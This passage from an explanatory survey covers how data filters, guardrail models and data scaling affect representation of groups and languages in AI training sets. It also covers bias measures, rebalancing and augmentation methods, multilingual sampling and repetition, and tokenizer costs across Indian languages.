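| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

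The sexual-vocabulary list flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people (people who are not transgender). The other three filters did not flag sentences about transgender people more often, but all three guardrails did, even though their developers work on different continents and define harm differently.

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters disproportionately remove mentions of marginalised groups. The table can't establish this by itself, because it omits sentences that no filter flagged. Suppose the four filters together flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 100 of 1,000 about cisgender people, and the sexual-vocabulary list accounts for 77 of the flagged sentences about transgender people and 48 of those about cisgender people. The table would look much the same, but a developer who used all four filters would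 remove equal numbers from both groups. A developer who used only the sexual-vocabulary list would remove more sentences about transgender people. The C4 and DataComp audits, which did count unflagged material, make a real difference in removal rates more plausible.

The regional results need even more caution. The list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, while Dolma flagged only 8.1%. The appendix doesn't give the number of sentences for each region, but there must have been at least 400 for Central America, because the slur list flagged 0.2% of them and a single match among fewer sentences would round to a higher figure. Still, such an extreme pattern might come from a few adult websites that repeat nearly identical advertisements, in which case it would be very weak evidence of how filters treat ordinary writing about Guatemala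 or Honduras.

The researchers also measured how closely the systems agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The sexual-vocabulary list scored about 0.5 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The guardrails may be reacting to the same words as the list, or the sentences may really be sexual. The guardrails also flagged several thousand sentences that had passed every filter. Most of Llama Guard's flags on these sentences were for privacy or intellectual property, which the filters don't try to detect.

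Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters flagged and 91.3% of the content that guardrails flagged. They often thought the text was useful. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged an explanation of how doctors scrape skin to examine a wart, and one student objected that people with the condition would lose health information.

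These percentages probably exaggerate how much flagged content people would keep. The researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are likely to be the hard cases. Two students also can't represent the range of opinion about what is harmful. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46, because two people who keep nearly everything will often agree by chance. Their reasons also sometimes conflicted. They marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because they found them demeaning, but kept others because sex workers might otherwise disappear from the data.

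### What a larger dataset adds

Even a tiny share of a very large dataset may supply enough examples of a group. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). They gathered 100 billion images with their captions or page titles, removed harmful images and personal information, and applied no quality or language filter. They then drew random subsets of one billion and ten billion.

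The researchers trained models of three sizes to match pictures with text. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so it went through the smallest dataset 100 times, the middle one ten times or the largest once. Models of the same size therefore used the same amount of computation, and only the variety of the examples differed.

The clearest gain came on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world. The model had to identify the country after seeing ten examples from each. With the middle-sized model, accuracy rose from 35.9% on ten billion examples to 41.7% on 100 billion. The largest model improved by a similar amount. Its other results were mixed:

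| Largest model | Trained on 10 billion | Trained on 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, Western benchmarks | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Average error, cultural diversity | 41.8% | 39.5% |
| Average error, high-resource languages | 43.1% | 41.8% |
| Average error, low-resource languages | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Largest accuracy gap between world regions | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Largest accuracy gap between income bands | 33.0 points | 32.1 points |
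| Chooses "male" over "female" for a random picture | 85.0% | 86.6% |

Scores on the Western benchmarks, which include standard tests of object recognition and caption matching, hardly changed. A developer who used only those tests would conclude that the extra 90 billion examples were worthless.

A larger dataset didn't help every language that had little data. Telugu made up 0.036% of the data, or about 36 million examples in the full set. The largest model's error in finding a picture from a Telugu description fell from 84% to 80%. Māori made up about 0.001%, and the model still failed more than 99% of the time.

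Wang and colleagues report that more data reduced differences in accuracy between groups. Their results support this for world regions, where the gap shrank for all three model sizes. In the middle-sized model, accuracy on pictures from Africa rose from 91.8% to 93.5%, while Europe's rose only slightly. But in the smallest model, much of the narrowing came from worse results for Europe. The income gap hardly changed, and it grew slightly in the middle-sized model. Even with 100 billion examples, the largest model recognised 34% of objects from the poorest homes and 66% of those from the richest.

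More data also left two other biases in place. Models still chose "male" over "female" for around 85% of random pictures, a measure of *representation bias*. *Association bias*, measured by asking the model to choose between pairs such as "secretary" and "manager" for pictures of men and women, did not improve either. One would expect this from random subsets, because a dataset ten times as large contains the same proportions. The larger dataset has more examples of rare things, but men make up the same share of it and appear in the same jobs.

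The gains may also matter less for chatbots that can interpret pictures. When the researchers built their middle-sized models into PaliGemma, a system that writes text about images, the larger dataset didn't consistently improve results across a broad set of tasks. Those tasks mostly didn't test cultural knowledge, so the larger dataset may still have helped there.

### Quality filtering and rare languages in the same study

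To test filtering, Wang and colleagues made three English datasets of five billion pairs each. The first was a random sample, the second contained pairs that CLIP scored highly, and the third contained pairs selected by a classifier trained on the web data. The table gives the results after each model had processed 30 billion examples.

| Training data | Average error, Western benchmarks | Average error, cultural diversity |
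|---|---|---|
| Random English sample | 23.2% | 49.5% |
| CLIP filter | 22.1% | 55.0% |
| Other classifier | 23.4% | 61.8% |

CLIP filtering improved the Western average by about one point and worsened the cultural average by more than five. Most of that loss came from tasks where the model guesses where a photograph was taken. Those tasks measure whether a model has learned differences between places, but few users need it to guess a photograph's location. On the more practical task of naming the objects in Dollar Street pictures, the CLIP filter raised the error by two points, while the other filter lowered it by two.

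CLIP filtering reduced representation bias. The model trained on the random sample was 31 percentage points from an even split between "male" and "female", while the CLIP-filtered model was 14 points from one. Hong and colleagues found that CLIP filtering increased the surplus of men in another dataset, so counting faces in the training data may be a poor way to predict this bias.

The researchers also raised seven rare languages to 1% of the training examples each: Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Māori, Swahili and Telugu. Together they had made up 0.8% of the data. With the full dataset and the middle-sized model, the error in matching a picture to a Filipino caption fell from 71% to 60%. The error fell by one or two points for Bengali and Hebrew, and didn't fall for Hindi. Results for other users got slightly worse. For example, the error on ImageNet's photographs rose from 28.5% to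 28.8%. Reaching 1% for a language as rare as Māori means repeating each example about a thousand times.

### The case for filtering

Developers filter web data because spam and broken pages waste computing time, and abusive pages can teach a model to produce abuse. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods they described. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups scarcer in the data. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues in which toxicity filtering made models' output safer but lowered their benchmark scores. Removing abusive pages can also benefit the groups they target, even if some mentions of those groups are lost. If the word "lesbian" appears mostly on pornographic pages in a dataset, that dataset is a poor source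 of information about lesbians.

Quality filters can raise benchmark scores, as the CLIP results show, but stricter filtering isn't always better. Gururangan and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which filtering aggressively with a GPT-3-style filter made a model worse at later tasks. *FineVision* (2025), a study of image-and-text data, found that filtering by scores from a prompted model generally did not improve on the unfiltered data.

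*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) suggests that quality classifiers help by removing very bad text, and that the text they keep doesn't particularly resemble the examples of good writing. If that is right, developers might get much of the benefit by discarding only the worst pages and keeping amateur but readable writing. The best cut-off depends on how much computing power is available, so one copied from another developer's model may be unsuitable.

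### Alternatives to the usual filters

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data, because the meaning of a word depends on its context and on who uses it. A classifier that reads the whole passage is the obvious replacement, but the 2026 audit only partly supports this idea. The Dolma classifier didn't flag sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people, but it flagged 50.9% of sentences about people questioning their gender, compared with 23.5% of those about men. The guardrails, which are much larger models that can take context into account, still flagged sentences about transgender people more often. Before replacing a blocklist, a developer should test the new classifier on harmless text about the groups concerned.

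A developer could correct some of the imbalance in image filtering by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of pairs in each language, instead of every pair above 0.243. Thai captions would then be ranked only against other Thai captions. This would preserve each language's share, but it wouldn't make CLIP any better at judging Thai captions, so the selection might be close to random. Developers would probably also need a filter trained on many languages. The experiments by Wang and colleagues don't settle the matter, because all three of their filtering datasets were in English. However, *FineVision* cites evidence that keeping only English pairs harms a model's cultural understanding and its results for poorer groups.

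A developer could detect the language of each paragraph instead of the whole page. Lucy and colleagues found that pages with more non-English paragraphs got lower English scores, so this might stop a filter from discarding the English half of a bilingual page from Taiwan or Poland. It would not help when the detector misclassifies English text as another language because it contains unfamiliar names.

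Some developers avoid the problem by starting from sources they already know. *BLOOM* (2022), which introduced a multilingual language model, notes that developers who collect and filter web pages usually lose track of who wrote them, and that compiling documented sources makes a dataset easier to describe and manage. Choosing sources this way takes far more human work per page and favours communities that already have archives, publishers or organisations to represent them.

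A developer can audit any filter by taking a random sample of pages before filtering and calculating the share of each group's pages that the filter removes. If it removes 12% of pages by nurses and 4% of those by lawyers, the developer can read some of the nurses' pages to find out why. Developers can do this for occupations and places, without guessing anyone's race or sex, by using the "about" pages that Lucy and colleagues used. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish such rates with their word lists and to consult the groups affected. An audit costs little compared with training a model, and it can reveal a bad rule while the removed pages are still available.

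## How training data passes stereotypes to models

Suppose a filter removed pictures of men and women at exactly the same rate, and the finished dataset held equal numbers of both. A model could still learn from it that managers are men and secretaries are women. Here is such a dataset of 200 captioned photographs:

| | Manager | Secretary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Men | 80 | 20 | 100 |

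Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, measure the two problems separately. Representation bias is a first-order statistic, which means it depends only on how often each group appears. It is the largest gap between the share a group has and the share the developer wants it to have:

representation bias = max over groups of |target share − actual share|

With a target of half women and half men, the table scores zero. Association bias is a second-order statistic, because it depends on how often a group and an attribute appear together:

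association bias = max over groups and attributes of |P(attribute, inside the group) − P(attribute, outside the group)|

In the table, 20% of the women and 80% of the men are managers, so the association bias is 0.6. Conversely, a dataset with 160 men and 40 women, in which half of each group are managers, has a representation bias of 0.3 but no association bias. More data alone corrects neither bias, as the experiment with 100 billion images showed.

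Both measures also apply to models, with average predicted probabilities in place of counts. A model has representation bias if it picks "man" over "woman" for a picture of an empty street. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used a CLIP model to name the occupations of people in photographs. The model showed association bias by labelling 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

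### The people in LAION-400M

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web pictures with captions, used to train many open models. The captions often don't mention the sex or race of the people shown, so Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the pictures automatically in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*.

A detection program drew a box around each person it found. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left almost 200 million boxes in 108 million pictures. Three image-interpreting models labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers built a set of 100,000 examples from the boxes on which the models agreed and used it to train a classifier, which labelled the rest. They built a second classifier for race and ethnicity in much the same way, with seven categories.

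The gender labels look reliable, except those for some people whom the classifier judged by their clothes alone. The race labels are much less reliable. When two people checked 648 images, their agreement with the classifier averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, and their agreement with each other was only 0.65. The labels therefore record how someone looks to a stranger, which can differ from how that person identifies.

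About 42% of the boxes contained men and 35% contained women. White people appeared in 28%, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. Race was unclear in over half the boxes.

Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Among the matching pictures, the share showing people who looked Middle Eastern was 206% higher than usual. The share was 57% higher for men and 51% higher for Black people, but 22% lower for both White and East Asian people. Captions for pictures of Middle Eastern people were also the most often negative in tone. Among captions that weren't neutral, 40% of those for Middle Eastern people were negative, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women.

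A model that learns by matching whole captions to whole pictures can link crime words in the captions to the people pictured, even when those people are victims or lawyers rather than the accused.

### How closely models follow the data

Girrbach and colleagues used the same labels to test whether a model's stereotypes match those in its training data. They calculated the share of women in the pictures for each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". They then measured how much more closely CLIP matched each word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. They also used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 100 pictures per category and counted the women.

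A linear fit to the data's figures explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias across categories, depending on the test photographs, and about 64% of the variation for Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion versions tested were trained on a larger LAION collection, so that comparison assumes the two collections are similar.

The two-thirds figure measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between the training pictures and the generated ones, not the share of each stereotype that the data causes. If a generator drew every occupation ten percentage points more male than its training pictures, the line would still fit perfectly and the figure would miss the shift. Some of the unexplained variation may come from indirect links, such as "captain" often appearing near "ship" and ships often appearing with men. The test for race was inconclusive because too few categories appeared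 often enough with people who weren't White.

Researchers can also study the role of data by comparing models with different training sets. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. Each test checked whether a model placed one group closer than another to pleasant words or pictures. The choice of training data was the strongest predictor of the results. The model's architecture, its size and the number of training examples had no significant effect.

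Models trained on heavily filtered datasets showed stronger associations. Models whose data a neural network had selected for quality scored highest, while those trained on the reference dataset, Conceptual 12M, scored among the lowest. Its creators had replaced people's names with the word "person", which may have removed some clues about sex and race. However, the overall score combines tests about people with tests of whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more than it does insects. A model that has learned more about the world will score higher on the flower tests, so part of the effect of filtering may be unrelated to prejudice.

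### Why studies disagree about later tasks

Developers rarely use CLIP alone. They build it into search tools, image generators and chatbots, and two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether its biases carry over to those systems.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, found that biases in a model's internal associations carry over to its search results. For each portrait, the researchers measured how much closer CLIP placed it to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 best-matching words and averaged how positive those words were. Across 114 analyses of this general kind, with three models and six groups, the average correlation between a model's internal associations and its search results was 0.83.

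In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) took ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to the same language model. They trained only the connecting layers, first to write captions and then to answer questions about pictures. In 28 comparisons, they found no significant correlation between a CLIP model's original bias and the bias of the finished system.

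The main difference between the studies is the extra training. The retrieval study used CLIP's representations unchanged and calculated both the internal bias and the search results from the same distances between words and pictures. This shared method partly accounts for the high correlation, although the correlation varied between groups. In the other study, the connecting layers were trained to translate each CLIP model's output into a form that one fixed language model could use, which made the ten systems more alike. The average similarity between their representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994, so little difference remained for the original bias to explain.

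The studies also differ in that Ghate and colleagues compared pictures within a single model, while Ramos and colleagues ranked models against each other. If all ten finished systems had inherited the same stereotype, the ranking would have shown no correlation. Ten models is also a very small sample, and even the strongest correlation, 0.61, was not statistically significant. All ten came from a family trained on LAION data, so they differed mainly in size, architecture and amount of training, factors that hardly affected bias in the 131-model comparison.

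This explanation fits a 2023 experiment, cited by Ramos and colleagues, in which the bias of a pretrained vision model affected later tasks only when the new training data was scarce or itself biased. Developers who adapt a model with plenty of new data should therefore check that data first. If they use the model without further training, they should expect it to keep its stereotypes.

### Whether models exaggerate their data

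Bias amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for it in Stable Diffusion with 62 occupations. They measured how much further the share of women was from 50% in generated pictures than in training pictures:

amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training − 50|

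Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, which is 15 points further from an even split. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points. But the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender, whereas about 60% of the training captions did. People mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics specified it, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using training captions more like the prompts.

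| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 points |

Among training images of engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures. The model had learned which images usually went with the word "engineer" when no gender was given. Some amplification remained for certain prompts, so caption wording probably doesn't explain all of the amplification. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) also found no consistent pattern for Stable Diffusion. The model's gender bias was stronger than that of its training data for firefighters, about the same for coaches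 and weaker for designers.

The cause of a stereotype matters for choosing a remedy, though it makes no difference to a user who asks for an engineer and nearly always gets a man. Adding pictures captioned "female engineer" could balance the number of men and women in the dataset but barely change what the model generates for "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the way people phrase their requests.

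### Should a model match the real world?

One objection is that a model should reflect real frequencies. If nine in ten mechanics are men, a generator that draws equal numbers of men and women gives a false picture of the trade. The objection is reasonable for a documentary scene or a question about employment, but web data is a poor source of real frequencies.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, compared Google Images results with US census figures for 685 occupations. On average, men made up about 54% of each occupation in the census and 57.5% in the images (0.08 and 0.15 on a scale from −1, all women, to 1, all men). That average gap is modest, and search results from 2020 aren't a training set. The researchers also found that people who looked up occupations through images came away with stronger gender associations than people who used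 text.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women looked younger than men across occupations in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although the census shows no systematic age difference between men and women at work. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, the researchers also asked ChatGPT to write CVs for people with male and female names. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger on average and then ranked them as less qualified.

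A developer who wants a model to reflect real-world frequencies would therefore still have to correct the data. Some outputs are wrong whatever the frequencies are. Even if most nurses are women, for example, a model makes a mistake when it calls a particular female doctor a nurse.

### Rebalancing counts and associations

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues built an algorithm that corrects both kinds of bias before training. Software first guesses which groups and occupations appear in each picture and caption. The algorithm then gives every picture-caption pair a weight, q, between 0 and 1, and keeps the weights as even as possible while meeting two conditions:

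|average of q × (s − π)| ≤ ε

|average of q × (s − π) × y| ≤ ε

Here, s is 1 if the pair shows a given group and 0 otherwise, π is the group's target share, y is 1 if a given occupation appears, and ε is a small tolerance. The first condition limits representation bias and the second limits association bias. Each pair's weight sets its chance of staying in the dataset.

In the table of 200 photographs, the algorithm could keep all 20 female managers and all 20 male secretaries, but only about 20 from each of the larger cells, so it would discard about 120 pictures. The real dataset lost only about 10%, presumably because most web pictures don't show anyone in a listed occupation. The method also removes accurate associations. A developer who wanted the share of women in each job to match employment statistics would have to change the second condition.

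The clearest test used SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, trained on ten billion filtered examples. The researchers showed the model a picture of a man and one of a woman, asked which person had a given job, and measured the gap between how often it chose each sex. The table shows the results for the occupation with the largest gap on three sets of photographs, along with two measures of quality.

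| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Gender gap, UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Gender gap, MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Finding the right caption for a picture | 86.0% | 87.1% |

Balancing reduced the gap by 12% to 28%, so most of the bias remained, but quality didn't decline. The results were less favourable for ordinary CLIP models trained on less carefully filtered data. Balancing made them better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, a decline that a developer who tested only object recognition would miss. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced the difference between the two results to the loss of pictures of people, who rarely appear in the object tests but appear in over 40% of one of the matching tests.

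### How long balancing lasts

Training on balanced data from the start is expensive, so developers often fine-tune a finished model on a balanced set instead. To test whether fine-tuning works equally well, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained CLIP models on a billion examples in two stages, one on balanced data and one on the original data. They varied the order and length of the stages.

Models' representation bias reflected the data they were trained on last, even when that final stage was only 10% of training. A short period of fine-tuning can therefore correct a model's preference for "man" over "woman", but an equally short period on unbalanced data can bring the preference back. A company that releases a corrected model can't assume the correction will last after customers fine-tune the model.

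Association bias changed gradually with the total training time on balanced data, regardless of order. Using balanced data only for the last ten per cent of training did little to weaken the association between men and engineering. The researchers therefore recommend balancing the data from the start, but consider this insufficient on its own.

Editing the finished model has achieved less so far. Yasser and colleagues neutralised four of the 384 attention heads in their CLIP model. Attention heads are small components that combine information from different parts of a picture. This lowered a measure of the link between sex and predicted occupation only from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose slightly. The approach worked less well for age. Yasser and colleagues used it to locate bias and don't propose it as a remedy, because it can push errors towards another group.

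### Swapping words in text

For text, a developer can create the missing examples. Counterfactual data augmentation uses a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother", to copy each sentence with the gender reversed. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness in language models, offers a one-sided version, which keeps only the altered sentences, and a two-sided version, which also keeps the originals.

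If the 200 photographs were sentences, the two-sided version would produce 400 sentences, with 100 in each cell and no association bias. The one-sided version would produce 80 female managers and 20 male ones, which reverses the stereotype. That makes sense only to offset what a model has already learned. A third version swaps the words in a random half of the sentences, which balances the data on average without making it larger.

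Swapping words mechanically can produce odd text, such as a man who is pregnant with twins, and in languages with grammatical gender the rest of the sentence has to change too. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) measured how much this harms two older models, BERT and GPT-2. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage of cases in which it rates a meaningful sentence as more likely than a meaningless one.

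| | BERT: stereotype | BERT: language | GPT-2: stereotype | GPT-2: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| Swapped words | 58.55 | 68.41 | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Swapped words with added context | 57.75 | 78.67 | 56.13 | 75.25 |

For BERT, ordinary swapping lowered language ability by 11 points and reduced stereotyping by only about one point. In the improved version, a larger language model rewrote each swapped sentence with more natural context, and the researchers dropped the 30% that were most ambiguous to the smaller model. This recovered most of the lost ability and reduced stereotyping a little further.

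The rewriting requires extra computation, and the larger model could introduce its own stereotypes. Parihar and colleagues covered only two genders. The largest of their five models had about a billion parameters, so the losses may be quite different in current systems. A list of word pairs also can't address prejudice that depends on how someone writes, such as prejudice against a dialect.

### Correcting several attributes at once

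A developer who balances 20 groups against 100 occupations has 2,000 associations to remove, and these requirements can conflict. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran into this problem when they also balanced gender against proxies, objects that might link a group to a job indirectly. For example, a model may connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, and machinery often appears with men elsewhere in the data. Adding proxies reduced representation bias, but it left more association bias between gender and occupation than balancing occupations alone, probably because no set of weights could satisfy all the conditions together.

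Reducing bias on one attribute can also affect bias on others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained three language models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, to reduce gender bias and then tested them on nine attributes. Overall results improved, but when questions didn't contain enough information for a definite answer, bias over physical appearance grew significantly in all three models. Bias over sexual orientation and disability also increased on these questions.

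These side effects aren't always harmful. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) found both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations in religion when researchers targeted a different attribute. As an idea for future research, the paper suggests correcting attributes one at a time, starting with those least connected to the others. For now, a developer who corrects gender bias should retest race, religion, disability and other attributes, and should report results on ambiguous questions separately so that an improved average doesn't hide them.

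## Serving many languages with one model

Changing the mix of languages in the training data also has side effects. In a training run of fixed length, every extra page of Swahili replaces a page in another language, and the available text in a small language may run out long before training ends.

### Choosing each language's share

If developers left the mix alone, English would dominate it. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of multilingual training, notes that only 8% of the training data for Meta's Llama 3 was in other languages. A common way to raise the share of small languages is temperature sampling:

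share of a language = q^(1/T) ÷ (sum of q^(1/T) over all languages)

Here, q is the language's share of the raw data, counted in tokens, the units that a tokenizer produces. The developer chooses the temperature, T. Setting T = 1 keeps the raw proportions, and higher values make the shares more equal.

Suppose a developer has 990 billion tokens in one language and 10 billion in another, and trains on 1,000 billion tokens in total.

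| Exponent (1/T) | Small language's share of training | Passes through its text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 20.1% | 20 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 |

With an exponent of 0.3, the large language gets a weight of 0.99^0.3 = 0.997 and the small one gets 0.01^0.3 = 0.251. The small language's share is 0.251 ÷ 1.248, or about 20%. That is 200 billion tokens, so the model trains on the language's 10 billion tokens about 20 times. About a fifth of the large language's text goes unused.

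This formula has the same form as Rolf and colleagues' rule for dividing a data budget between groups, but it starts from the amount of text in each language rather than each group's share of the population. Under temperature sampling, a language with few websites is therefore not sampled more often if it has 100 million speakers.

Exponent-based sampling also does not account for how little text some languages have. If the developer added a third language with only 10 million tokens, an exponent of 0.3 would give it 2.5% of the run, and the model would go through its text about 2,500 times. Capped schemes prevent this much repetition. UniMax, a 2023 method that Longpre and colleagues used for their multilingual models, divides the training budget as evenly as possible while limiting passes through any language's text. With a limit of 15 passes, the two small languages would supply 150 billion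 and 150 million tokens, and the large language would supply the rest.

### How often a model can reread the same text

Repeating text in training costs less than collecting new text, but the model learns less from each pass. Eventually it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything else in that language. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes were nearly as good as new text, and developers widely adopted four as a practical limit.

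That experiment repeated the whole dataset. In a multilingual run, only the small languages repeat, while new English text keeps arriving. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this situation at Apple with more than 2,000 training runs. They restricted German to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, mixed it with English, and checked the pattern with French and Swahili. The best results came with as many as 15 to 20 passes. They estimate the value of repeated text as:

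effective tokens = U × [1 + c × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/c))]

U is the number of different tokens, r is the number of passes, and c is a constant the researchers fit to the results. If c were 15, for example, 20 passes would be worth about 12U tokens of fresh text, and no amount of repetition would be worth more than 16U.

The 20 passes in the worked example may therefore be reasonable, but are probably too many for a leading model. The largest model in the study had 805 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the best number of passes fell as models grew, because larger models memorise faster. The formula is also only a rough guide, since developers who followed its recommended mix would have wasted a median of 26% of their training tokens compared with the best mix in hindsight. A random sample of German websites is also more varied than the text available in many small languages, which may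 consist largely of religious translations and short encyclopedia entries.

Relaxing the quality filter can work better than training more times on the same filtered data. In Sedova and colleagues' experiment on English web text, a model trained on the top 10% of documents reached a loss of 2.33, while one trained repeatedly on the top 1% reached 2.80 (lower is better).

### How languages help and hinder each other

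Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using data in more than 400 languages. To find out how much one language helps another, they compared a model trained on equal parts of both with a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. They counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to predict the target language equally well:

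transfer score = (84 billion − tokens needed) ÷ 42 billion

A bilingual model that needs 84 billion tokens has trained on 42 billion in the target language, so the second language made no difference and the score is zero. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the second language hindered learning of the target language.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. Pairs that share a writing system interfered less, scoring −0.23 on average compared with −0.39 for other pairs, but sharing one usually didn't prevent interference. Help was often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much language A helped B did not predict how much B helped A. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the other scores.

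Languages interfere with each other because they compete for the same weights, a problem known as the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues describe it with this formula:

loss = L + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^α + B × K^(−0.04) ÷ D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The positive exponent, 0.11, means that adding languages uses up the model's capacity. The negative exponent, −0.04, means that each language then needs slightly less text of its own. The scores for pairs combine both effects, which may be why the averages are negative.

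By this formula, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without harming the existing ones needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data in total, or 32% less text per language. Training takes about 3.8 times as much computation, compared with four times as much for four separate models of the original size. Sharing one model therefore saves very little computation in training, and the larger model needs more computation for every answer. The main saving is in data, which small languages lack. The formula assumes equal shares for all languages and does not account for repeated text, so the saving is uncertain for languages with so little text that it must be repeated in training.

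### Why the same sentence costs more in some languages

The tokenizer creates another inequality before the model processes any text. Most tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, while a Hindi or Amharic character takes three. The developer's program repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text into a new unit until the vocabulary is full, often at 100,000 to 250,000 entries. A script that is rare in the sample gets few merges, so its words stay split into many small units.

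*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares tokenizers on 2,009 sentences professionally translated into the languages of India. The table shows how many tokens each language needs per token of the same text in English. Sarvam is an Indian AI company.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
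| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.78 |

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same text. OpenAI's newer tokenizer has closed most of the gap for Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, but Odia still needs five times as many tokens as English, and Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, does slightly worse than before. Sarvam's results suggest that this is a choice about the tokenizer rather than a property of the languages. Mizo uses the Latin alphabet and still needs nearly twice as many tokens, so the script isn't the only cause. (Arimbur and colleagues have developed a competing tokenizer, but they left it out of this comparison.)

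A tokenizer's vocabulary has limited room, so adding entries for one language leaves fewer for others. An earlier Sarvam model, with a vocabulary of only 68,000 entries, handles Marathi almost as efficiently as English but needs 7.4 times as many tokens for Urdu. It also needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o does.

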